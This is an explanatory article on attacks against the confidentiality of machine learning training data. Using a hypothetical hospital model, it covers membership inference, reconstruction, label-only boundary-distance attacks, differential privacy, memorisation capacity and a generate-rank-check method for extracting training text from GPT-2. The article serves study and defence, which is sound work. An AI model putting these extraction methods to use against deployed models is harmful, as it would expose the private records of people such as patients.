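# Attacks on the confidentiality of machine learning training data, and what attackers with zero, partial and full knowledge can extract

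## What counts as stealing training data from a model, and what can an attacker know?

In machine learning, a program is fitted to examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rules. The fitted program, called a model, is often shared more widely than the examples. For instance, a hospital may keep its patient records private but publish a model trained on them, or let outsiders query the model over the internet. In an attack on the confidentiality of training data, the attacker uses the model to learn about the records.

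In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the theft of training data to work on plain statistics that predates today's models. Dinur and Nissim showed how to recover individual records from aggregate figures about a database, and Homer and colleagues showed how to tell from genomic statistics whether a given person's data had gone into them. Stealing the model itself, meaning its structure or its parameters, is a separate matter, although Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) class both as attacks on confidentiality in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). Cryptographic methods can hide the data during training, but as Vassilev and colleagues point out, people who query the finished model may still learn about the records it was trained on.

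### From data to a released model

Suppose the hospital has treated several thousand people for an infectious disease and wants to predict which new patients will need intensive care. Each record pairs an input *x* (age, sex, postcode, test results, other illnesses) with a label *y* (whether the patient needed intensive care). *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes the usual way of turning such data into a model as a pipeline.

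The hospital first splits its records into a training set of, say, 10,000 and a smaller test set. It may then augment the training set, usually with altered copies of real examples. With medical scans, it could flip each image or add noise to it. Many software libraries do this automatically, and few users inspect the result.

Training comes next. A model is a function $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on its parameters θ, also called weights: thousands or billions of numbers. The training algorithm looks for the parameters that minimise

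$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \Omega(\theta).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's prediction for record *i* is from the true label, and the sum averages it over all *n* training records. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. If the model gave 90% to intensive care and the patient ended up there, the loss is about 0.1; at 50% it is about 0.7. The term Ω, the regulariser, penalises needlessly complicated models, for instance by increasing with the size of the parameters. Most neural networks train by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a small batch of records, adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and repeats this with the next batch, so every record influences the parameters.

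Then the hospital validates the model by measuring its accuracy on the test set and the gap between training and test accuracy, which shows how closely the model has fitted its training examples. If both look good, the hospital releases the model by publishing the parameters for download or by setting up a query service, often called an API, that takes inputs and returns predictions. Neither check measures what else the parameters contain, and Song and colleagues suspect that many data holders never ask.

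### Five kinds of leak

Anna is one of the hospital's patients. An attacker who wants to learn about her or the hospital can pursue five goals.

- **Membership inference.** The attacker already has Anna's details and wants to know whether her record was in the training set. Everyone in that set had the disease, so a yes gives away her diagnosis. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, use much the same case.
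- **Attribute inference.** The attacker knows most of Anna's record, her age and postcode and some test results, and works out a missing field such as her HIV status.
- **Property inference.** The target is a fact about the whole training set, with no interest in Anna. Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, give the ratio of women to men among the patients as an example.
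- **Reconstruction.** The attacker recovers Anna's record, exactly or approximately.
- **Extraction.** This is reconstruction in which a generative model itself outputs the record. If the hospital also trains a text generator on its discharge letters, an attacker may be able to prompt it until it prints Anna's letter.

Researchers distinguish between these attacks in different ways. Rigaki and Garcia count attribute inference as a form of reconstruction. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found no agreed definition of reconstruction and reserve the word for recovering the entire training set. They describe membership inference as a decision problem, because the attacker has a candidate record and needs a yes or no, and reconstruction as a search problem. In principle, an attacker with a perfect membership test could also solve the search problem by testing every possible record, but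 there are far too many possible images for this to be practical. If a hospital record has a single unknown yes-or-no field, however, there are only two candidates, and a membership test accurate enough to tell them apart would reveal the missing value.

A harder dispute is over what counts as a leak. In model inversion, an attacker adjusts an input until the model confidently assigns it to a particular class. Against a face recogniser, where each class is one person, this can yield a recognisable face. That face is representative of the class, though, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the attack does not directly reconstruct the training data. Attribute inference raises the same problem. If smoking makes intensive care more likely for everybody, the hospital's model may help someone guess that Anna smokes even if her record was not in the training data. Salem and colleagues distinguish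 attacks that succeed against members of the training set from those that succeed against anyone in the population. An attack shows that the model retained something about members only if its effect is specific to them.

Success also needs a baseline. If 95% of patients are HIV-negative, an attacker who always guesses "negative" is right 95% of the time without any model. Salem and colleagues therefore measure an attacker's advantage as

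$$\mathrm{Adv} = \frac{\Pr[\text{correct}] - G}{1 - G},$$

where *G* is the success rate of the best guess from prior knowledge alone. Raising the 95% to 96% gives an advantage of 0.2, on a scale where 0 means that the model was no help and 1 means a perfect attack.

### The membership game

Cryptographers define security through games between an attacker and a referee, whom they call the challenger, and researchers on training data have borrowed the device. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, state the game for membership in five steps:

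1. The challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side, it picks a record from the training set; on the other, it draws a fresh record from the population that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands this record to the attacker.
4. The attacker, who may query the model and draw further records from the population, answers "member" or "non-member".
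5. The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so the advantage here is twice the winning probability, minus one.

Small changes to the rules change what the game measures. It measures average risk when the challenger picks the record at random, but worst-case risk when the attacker may choose it. The attacker will pick an outlier, such as a patient so unusual that the model is unlikely to handle the case well unless that patient was in its training data. Salem and colleagues credit Yeom and colleagues with identifying a problem in step 2. If half the population shares one identical record, that record is almost certain to be in the training set, and the rules then bar it from appearing as a non-member. An attacker who answers "member" whenever this record appears gains an advantage of nearly one half without looking at the model.

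Two rates describe an attacker's answers better than the share of games won. The true-positive rate is the proportion of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of non-members that the attacker calls members. Most attacks compare a score with a threshold, and moving the threshold to lower the false-positive rate tends to lower the true-positive rate too.

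In practice, the important measure of an attack is its true-positive rate when its false-positive rate is very low. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 training patients live in a city of a million. An attack with a 5% false-positive rate wrongly flags 49,500 people as being in the data, so even if it also catches every patient, about five in six of its flags are wrong. At a 0.1% rate, it wrongly flags only 990 people. If it then finds just a tenth of the patients, about half of its flags are right, which compromises the privacy of those 1,000 patients.

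An attack's average accuracy doesn't show whether it can identify any members with confidence. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks: one identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, and the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is practically useless. The researchers found the same problem in a real attack, which labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. Against an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, this attack was 60% accurate. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. It recognised non-members very well, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members.

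*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) still evaluates its new attack by the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates, and reports a gain of more than 25% over strong earlier attacks.

### Zero, partial and full knowledge

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, lists four things an attacker might know before starting: the training data, the features (which measurements go into the model), the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters. Lists like this one are the basis for three levels of attacker knowledge.

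An attacker with **zero knowledge** knows only what the model is for, and can only send it inputs and read its answers. The term is unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography. NIST's taxonomy calls this a black-box attack. Biggio and Roli also use "zero-knowledge", but warn that the attacker always knows a little. For example, anyone who queries a classifier of animal pictures knows that it takes pixels and was trained on pictures of animals, and someone who queries the hospital's model can guess what a patient record looks like.

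An attacker with **partial knowledge** also knows something about the architecture (the model's internal layout), the training method, the data distribution or part of a record. NIST calls this gray-box, and Biggio and Roli call it limited knowledge. In Biggio and Roli's typical case, the attacker knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the training data or the parameters, and collects similar data to train a stand-in model. An attacker targeting the hospital's model might use another hospital's records.

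**Full knowledge** covers the architecture, the training method and the weights. NIST's term for this is white-box, and Biggio and Roli's is perfect knowledge, but both fit poorly here because their definitions include the training data. Including it makes sense when an attacker wants to get spam past a filter, because knowing the filter's training data helps, but not when the training data is what the attacker is trying to steal.

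The strongest attacker who still has something to steal knows every training record but one. Salem and colleagues, following Balle and colleagues, define this attack as a game in which the attacker receives the training algorithm, the finished model and all the other records, and must produce the missing one. A training pipeline is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attacker can reconstruct the missing record to within an error of η with probability greater than γ. Wen and colleagues leave this attacker out of their comparison as too far from ordinary settings, and few people will ever know 9,999 of the hospital's 10,000 records. The game is still useful because if this attacker fails to recover Anna's record, one who knows less will not do better.

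### Knowledge, access and influence

Papers define "white-box" differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they have some information about the model or its training data. Rigaki and Garcia require the complete parameters or the gradients, which are computed during training to adjust the parameters. NIST also requires the training data. So a person who downloads the hospital's published weights but has none of its records is a white-box attacker in most privacy papers and a gray-box attacker by NIST's definition.

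Much of the confusion comes from using one label for separate questions, including what the attacker **knows** and what **access** the attacker has to the finished model. Black-box access means the attacker can only query the model. Some services return a probability for every class, others return only a label, and some limit the number of queries. White-box access means the attacker can read the parameters. Access can also grow over time. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) warns that an insider may leak a model, or that somebody may recover it from a device that runs it. A hospital that relies on its query service to keep the weights secret is assuming that neither will happen.

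Finally, attackers differ in their **influence** on training. A passive attacker only studies the result, while an active attacker changes some of the data, the starting weights or the code before or during training. NIST lists control of training data, the model and source code separately from the attacker's knowledge. Biggio and Roli also treat influence separately, calling an attack causative if it influences training and exploratory if it does not.

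The table places six typical attackers on the three axes. Two of them need explaining. In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together without pooling their records. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends updates to a central server, which combines them and sends back the new model. A supplier of base weights provides a general model that a hospital trains further on its own patients' records.

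| Attacker | Knowledge | Access to the model | Influence on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| API customer | Zero, or partial if the hospital describes its model or data | Queries | None |
| Downloader of open weights | Full if the training method is public, otherwise partial | Weights | None |
| Federated server | Usually full, apart from the records | Weights and participants' updates, round after round | None if it only watches; otherwise it can alter the model it sends back |
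| Data contributor | Partial: own records and their format | Usually queries | Some of the data |
| Supplier of base weights | Partial: architecture and starting weights | Queries, or final weights if released | Starting weights |
| Supplier of code | Architecture and whole training method; final weights only if released | Queries, or weights if released | Code |

The code supplier shows why the axes must be kept separate. Song and colleagues study a malicious provider who writes the hospital's training code in order to get at its data. This provider knows the whole method, but the code runs in a sealed environment that can't send messages out, and the provider sees neither the records nor the training run. If the hospital then offers only a query service, the provider gets what any customer gets, which in the most restrictive version is a single label per query. Calling the provider and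 an ordinary customer both black-box attackers would describe their access accurately but badly understate the danger from the provider, who influenced the parameters and knows which queries to send.

### Differential privacy

Error rates describe one attack at a time, and a better attack may appear next month. Differential privacy puts a limit on the training algorithm instead. Let *M* be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that differ in one record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

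$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

One patient's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection, and the guarantee is called pure when δ = 0.

The inequality translates directly into the error rates of the membership game. *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) writes it as a bound on an attacker's false alarms and missed detections, which rearranges to

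$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who tolerates a false-positive rate of 0.1% can expect to identify at most 0.27% of members, or about 27 of the hospital's 10,000 patients. As Papernot stresses, this bound holds whatever the attacker knows. In the game that Salem and colleagues derive from the definition, the attacker even chooses both datasets and only has to tell which one the challenger used.

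The strength of the promise depends on ε. The 2020 US census release used 19.61, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and $e^{19.61}$ is about 330 million, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the formula rules out nothing. The actual leakage may be far smaller, since such analyses often assume the worst case, but the formula alone cannot show that. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's advice on judging these promises. The definition also covers only single records. The share of women among the hospital's patients hardly changes when one record does, so an algorithm can satisfy the inequality and still reveal that share.

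## Why do models retain their training data at all?

A model that predicts well for new patients has learned patterns that many patients share, but it may also have fit details peculiar to Anna. Large neural networks can fit the quirks of their training data and still do well on new data. Statistical theory long suggested that a model flexible enough to fit every quirk would predict badly on new data, so good results seemed to show that the model had not fit them.

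### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much neural networks can memorize. They took CIFAR10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled "truck". Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can only learn them by memorizing each one.

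With the training settings unchanged, a network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted 100% of the random training labels but scored 9.78% on the test pictures, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored between 86% and 89% on the test. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes, and about 90% with regularisers switched on. Networks also fitted labels attached to pure noise.

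So a network that classifies new photographs well has enough capacity to store an arbitrary answer for every picture in its training set. The experiment doesn't show how much of that capacity the network uses when the labels are true. It also covers only labels, and fifty thousand labels at 3.3 bits each come to about 20 kilobytes, the size of seven of the uncompressed pictures. Theorists are still working on why such flexible networks generalise at all, a question *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes up. Whatever the explanation, the spare capacity matters for privacy because someone who writes the training code can fill it on purpose, and ordinary training may fill some of it by accident.

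### The gap between training and test

One sign of accidental storage is a model that does better on its training records than on new ones. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned that gap into an attack. Suppose the loss can never exceed some number *B*. The attacker queries the model with a record, computes the loss, and answers "non-member" with probability loss/*B*. Non-members have higher losses on average, so they get that answer more often. The attacker's advantage in the membership game is exactly

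$$\mathrm{Adv} = \frac{\text{average test loss} - \text{average training loss}}{B}.$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the attack labels every correctly classified record a member. Against a CIFAR10 network with 100% training accuracy and 89% test accuracy, its advantage is 0.11. Its false-positive rate is high, because it labels 89% of non-members as members. But it needs only one query, and it proves that any gap between training and test accuracy leaks some membership information.

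A second attack by Yeom and colleagues compares a record's loss with the average training loss. They tested it on equal numbers of members and non-members. For networks trained to read handwritten digits, which barely overfit, 50.5% of the records it labeled as members were members. The figure rose to 87.4% for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, which overfit much more.

A small gap is less reassuring than these figures suggest, because it is an average. Suppose the hospital's model does equally well on 99% of patients whether or not it trained on them, but gets the most unusual 1% right only if it trained on them. The gap is then one percentage point, which would look good in validation, but 100 of the 10,000 training patients are exposed. Overfitting is enough to cause a leak, but it isn't necessary. Yeom and colleagues also proved that a training algorithm designed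 to help the attacker can reveal membership almost perfectly while hardly widening the gap. In their test on handwritten digits, an attacker with this help had an advantage of at least 0.9 against networks whose training and test accuracy differed by less than two points.

### Why rare records are worth storing

The odd 1% may be more than an unlucky by-product of training. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the most accurate possible model has to memorise such cases. His measure of memorisation compares models trained with and without record *i*:

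$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[f_{S}(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[f_{S \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i].$$

The model $f_S$ is trained on the whole dataset *S*, and $f_{S \setminus i}$ is trained on all of *S* except record *i*. A value near 1 means the model gets the label right only because it saw that record. The average of this quantity over records and datasets equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, and therefore the advantage of Yeom's simplest attack. Feldman's argument has four premises.

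1. Each class is a mixture of many subgroups. "Needs intensive care" covers elderly people with heart failure, young people with an immune disorder, and so on. Members of a subgroup tend to share an outcome, so getting one of them right helps with the others.
2. Subgroup sizes have a long tail: a few are common and a great many are rare. A training set will then contain many subgroups with exactly one member.
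3. For many subgroups, the other records don't reveal the right label. The model has to see an example.
4. The learning algorithm doesn't know in advance how common each subgroup is. A lone patient may belong to a subgroup that makes up one in 10,000 of the population, so that others like them will probably turn up later, or to one so rare that the hospital will never see another. One record can't settle which.

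Remembering the first kind of patient improves accuracy, and remembering the second kind achieves almost nothing. Since the algorithm can't tell them apart, it does best by remembering both. Feldman puts a price on refusing:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau \times \text{expected number of lone examples the model gets wrong},$$

where τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared once in the data. He works this out for 50,000 records and 50,000 subgroups whose sizes follow Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the records are then the only one of their kind, and each one that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to the error. With ten equally common classes, a model that learned nothing from these records would still guess a tenth of them correctly. Its error would be about 7 percentage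 points above the best possible, which is about 15%.

Models trained with differential privacy offer some support for the idea that memorisation improves accuracy, because a small ε prevents them from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites results in which private models scored 98% on handwritten digits, against 99.2% for non-private models, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, against 92.8%. Private training also reduces accuracy in other ways, so the lack of memorisation can't explain the whole gap.

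The third premise seems the most open to doubt, because a model that starts with broad medical knowledge might predict the outcome for a rare subgroup without having seen a case. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) finds it unclear how far results of this kind extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), however, argues that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. The theorem requires a model to keep only a rare patient's label, not the whole record.

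### How many bits fit in a model

A language model may predict a sentence well because it has stored the sentence or because it has learned English, which makes it hard to measure how much the model has stored. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed the second possibility by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits of information and each string carried 704, and no string helped to predict another.

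A trained model gives each string a probability *p*, and a compression program can use the model to encode the string in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a 704-bit string can be encoded in 200 bits, the model must hold the other 504. The researchers added up these savings over all strings and enlarged the training set until the total stopped rising. For GPT-2-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision stored no training data.

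Later measurements varied with the set-up. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string test by retraining all the weights of a small model and got 3.95 bits per parameter at 32-bit precision. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on random facts and measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits on their larger datasets, close to the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li had found with invented biographies. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a test with random labels gave only 0.78 bits.

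Basareh and colleagues also report that the number of facts a model can hold grows exponentially with the width of its layers, and they attribute earlier, less favourable results to short training and limited tuning. This doesn't overturn the estimates per parameter, because their growth law leaves out the table that holds one entry for each person or place. At the largest size, this table had 99% of the parameters, and with it included, capacity levels off at about 2 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable approximation for one kind of model and one kind of data, but a range of 2 to 4 is safer for language models in general.

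Meta's Llama 3, in its version with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 3.6 = 2.88 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} \approx 3.6 \text{ gigabytes},$$

or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. At a typical four bytes per token, the text takes up about 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the capacity. (Morris and colleagues give 7 terabytes, which looks low at under half a byte per token, but even that is about 2,000 times the capacity.) The sum stretches a measurement on small models by a factor of 400, and it probably overstates what is left for individual records. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that general knowledge crowds out random facts and leaves them a budget orders of magnitude below the parameter count.

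Such a model can hold at most a small fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues therefore predict that once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, an attacker who relies on the loss can't tell that the average training example was in the training set. Llama 3 trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. But a small fraction of 60 terabytes is still a lot of text, and the same capacity would hold 41 million of the random 64-token strings.

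The hospital, by contrast, may have little training data relative to its model's capacity. If it adapts a general language model to its discharge letters, it may train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. Tan and colleagues estimate that a common size of adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data. For 10,000 patients, that is about 1,000 bytes each, enough for a short letter.

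### Copies and model size

Models devote more of their capacity to some training data than to the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), the share of training text that models reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of three quantities: the number of copies in the training data, the size of the model, and the length of the passage in the prompt. The effect of size also appeared in other model families, while the effect of copies was less regular. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models seldom memorise text with few copies, and that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies.

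In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, an adapter retained more of a secret the more often the secret appeared in its training data. They planted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the data and trained the adapter on it for three passes. The adapter stored an average of 4.5 bits of an identifier planted once, which narrows some 90 million possibilities to about 4 million. It stored 18.9 bits of one planted four times, leaving fewer than 200 possibilities, and 23.8 bits of one planted 16 times, leaving about six. Training that only rewarded correct answers the model generated itself stored none of the identifiers, because the model never happened to generate one.

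Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed individual sequences through training in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They found that the duplicated sequences that models end up reciting need many repetitions because updates from other training data pull the parameters in conflicting directions and cause forgetting, which further copies have to repair. Larger models need fewer repetitions, according to the literature that *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews, and removing duplicates reduces memorisation and often improves the model. Near-copies have to be removed too. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that they account for most memorised content in large collections of text.

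Feldman's score measures how much deleting one copy of a record changes the model, whereas these findings concern whether the model can reproduce the record. This is why they seem to contradict Feldman's claim that the records most in need of memorising are the ones that appear once. If the hospital's data contain Anna's letter 50 times, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so that copy scores close to zero even if the model can reproduce the letter word for word. The record of a patient with a unique illness may score close to 1 even if the model could never print it. Removing duplicates therefore protects Anna's letter but does little for that patient.

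### Stored in the model or printed by it

Much of the confusion over memorisation comes from equating what a model contains with what it outputs. In *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) distinguish four terms. A model has **memorised** a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it can be recovered from the model by any means. **Reconstruction** is recovering that copy, whether through prompts or analysis of the weights. **Regurgitation** happens when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user wanted. **Extraction** is regurgitation that the user was trying to cause. A nurse who asks for a sample discharge letter and receives Anna's has seen regurgitation, while an attacker who tries a thousand prompts until the letter appears has extracted it.

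This definition of memorisation is narrower than Feldman's or Morris's because it excludes a stored label or a few bits of an identifier, though such fragments can still do harm. In some of their tests, Morris and colleagues could tell very reliably whether a sequence was in the training data (a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing), even though the models reproduced none of the training sequences.

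Output that matches the training data does not always prove memorisation either, since a model can complete a sum correctly without having seen it before. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large amounts of text without duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the correct completions came from predictable text. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of Stable Diffusion, which had memorised a training photograph and produced a near-exact copy of it when prompted with "Ann Graham Lotz". They contrast this with a generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, which was not memorised because no such picture existed to copy.

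The distinction matters in court. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copied articles, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model with unusual prompts. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that memorisation happens during training, and that a prompt can only bring out what is already in the model. The distinction also matters for the hospital, because a filter on its query service may stop the text generator from printing Anna's letter but doesn't remove the letter from the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

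## What can an attacker with zero knowledge learn from a model's answers?

An attacker who can only query the hospital's models can learn very different things from its classifier and its text generator. The classifier returns a prediction about the record the attacker sends, so it can't print Anna's record. But if the attacker already has her details, the prediction may reveal whether her record was in the training set. The text generator may reproduce text from a discharge letter that the attacker has never seen.

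### Confidence as a sign of membership

In the simplest membership attack, the attacker sends the model a record and guesses that it was in the training set if the highest probability in the answer exceeds a threshold. This works because models tend to give higher top probabilities for records they were trained on. If the hospital's classifier usually gives its top answer a probability of about 80% for new patients but 99% for Anna, she was probably in the training set. The attacker doesn't need the true label, which here is whether Anna went into intensive care, whereas the attacks by Yeom and colleagues do.

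Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed this attack in *ML-Leaks* by removing assumptions from an earlier one by Shokri and colleagues. In the earlier attack, the attacker trained several shadow models, which are stand-ins for the target, to learn how a model's answers differ between members and non-members. The attacker had to know the target's structure and have data from the same distribution as its training data.

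The first attacker in *ML-Leaks* still has similar data but trains only one shadow model. Against a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, 95% of the records the attacker labelled as members were members (precision), and the attacker found 95% of all members (recall). Shokri's version, with ten shadow models, scored 95% and 94%. Knowing the target's structure also made little difference. On a set of shopping records, precision fell only from 89% to 86% when the shadow model had half the target's hidden units, batch size and regularisation.

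The second attacker has no similar data and trains the shadow model on something unrelated. A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts gave 94% precision and 93% recall against the CIFAR-100 photograph classifier. The attack uses only the three highest probabilities in each answer, which separate members from non-members in much the same way on many datasets, whatever their subject.

The third attacker, the one with zero knowledge, trains nothing and relies on the confidence threshold alone. To set the threshold, Salem and colleagues sent the model 1,000 random inputs, such as pictures of pure noise, to stand in for non-members. They set it at the confidence that only 10% of these inputs exceeded. On several datasets, a randomly chosen member got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen non-member more than 80% of the time. The third attacker did only slightly worse than the other two on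 most datasets, mainly in precision.

No fixed threshold suited every dataset, and the random-input method did poorly on one version of the shopping data. It also didn't apply to census records, because the researchers had no clear range to draw random values from. Hospital records would pose the same problem, so the attacker would probably need some partial knowledge, in the form of realistic records of other patients.

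The scores were also high largely because the target models were badly overfitted. The CIFAR-100 classifier correctly classified about 22% of new pictures and nearly all of its training pictures. An attacker who knew the true labels and called every correctly classified picture a member would have had a precision of about 82%. On the census records, where training and test accuracy differed by two percentage points, the first attacker did about as well as random guessing. Even the best result, 95% precision and 95% recall, is weaker than it sounds. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it means a false-positive rate of 5%, the same rate that made most accusations in the hospital's city wrong.

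### When the model returns only a label

Many services return only a label and hide the probabilities. A single query then shows only whether the model labels a record correctly, which is all that Yeom's simplest attack uses. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can recover much of the missing information by sending altered copies of the record and measuring how much it can be changed before the label changes.

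The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a confidence $h(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and its label changes where the confidence crosses 50%. The distance from a record *x* to that boundary is

$$\text{distance} = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(h(x))}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

In a linear model, a record with 90% confidence lies 2.2/‖w‖ from the decision boundary and one with 99% confidence lies 4.6/‖w‖ from it, so ranking records by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. Neural networks are not linear, but the researchers expected them to behave similarly close to the data.

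To measure the distance, the attacker starts from a random input that gets a different label and moves it towards the record. Each query shows which side of the boundary the input is on, so the attacker can follow the boundary until the input gets no closer to the record. If the remaining distance exceeds a threshold, the attacker calls the record a member. A record that the model mislabels is given a distance of zero. For data other than images, the researchers used a cruder measure. They added random noise to the record thousands of times and counted how often the label stayed the same.

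The table gives the accuracy of three attacks by Choquette-Choo and colleagues on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The last column uses the boundary distance for the two image datasets and random noise for the rest.

| Training data | Right or wrong, one query | Confidence scores | Labels only, many queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
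| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

On every dataset, attacks that used only labels came within four points of attacks that used confidence scores, though the extra queries did not help on the census records. Hiding the scores therefore protects members of the training data much less than it seems to.

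Withholding confidence scores does slow the attack. Matching the confidence-based attack took about 2,500 queries per record. At the prices the researchers cite, testing Anna alone would cost about $0.25, while testing everyone in the hospital's city would take 2.5 billion queries and cost $250,000. With fewer than 100 queries, an attacker still beat the one-query attack by four points. An attacker who reaches a query limit can open more accounts.

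Models trained on shifted copies of pictures are vulnerable to an attack that takes less effort, in which the attacker sends shifted copies too. In one experiment, training on shifted copies raised the model's test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the other attacks, but it strengthened this one because the model had learned to recognise the shifted copies as well as the originals.

These attackers had more than zero knowledge, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on a shadow model with the target's architecture and similar data. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) needs no shadow model. It measures how far random inputs lie from the decision boundary and sets the threshold from those distances. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual search for the shortest distance to the boundary failed for more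 than half of the samples, because the result depended on the random starting image. The accuracies in the table are averages over small, heavily overfitted models, and *OSLO* (2024) notes that existing label-only attacks have difficulty identifying many members at low false-positive rates.

### Getting a language model to recite

An attacker who has none of the training text can still generate a large amount of output from a language model and search it for training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) established a three-step method for doing this on GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages.

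1. **Generate.** The researchers produced 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third started from nothing, a third used extra randomness in the opening words for variety, and a third started from snippets of five to ten tokens taken from other web pages.
2. **Rank.** They scored each sample by how likely it was to be memorised, using six different measures.
3. **Check.** They picked 100 high-ranking samples for each combination of generation method and measure, 1,800 in all, searched for them on the web, and asked OpenAI to look for them in the training data.

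The obvious measure for ranking is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{-1/n},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Memorised text has a low perplexity, but so does text that repeats one phrase over and over or counts from 1 to 100. Among samples that started from nothing, only 9% of the candidates picked by perplexity were memorised.

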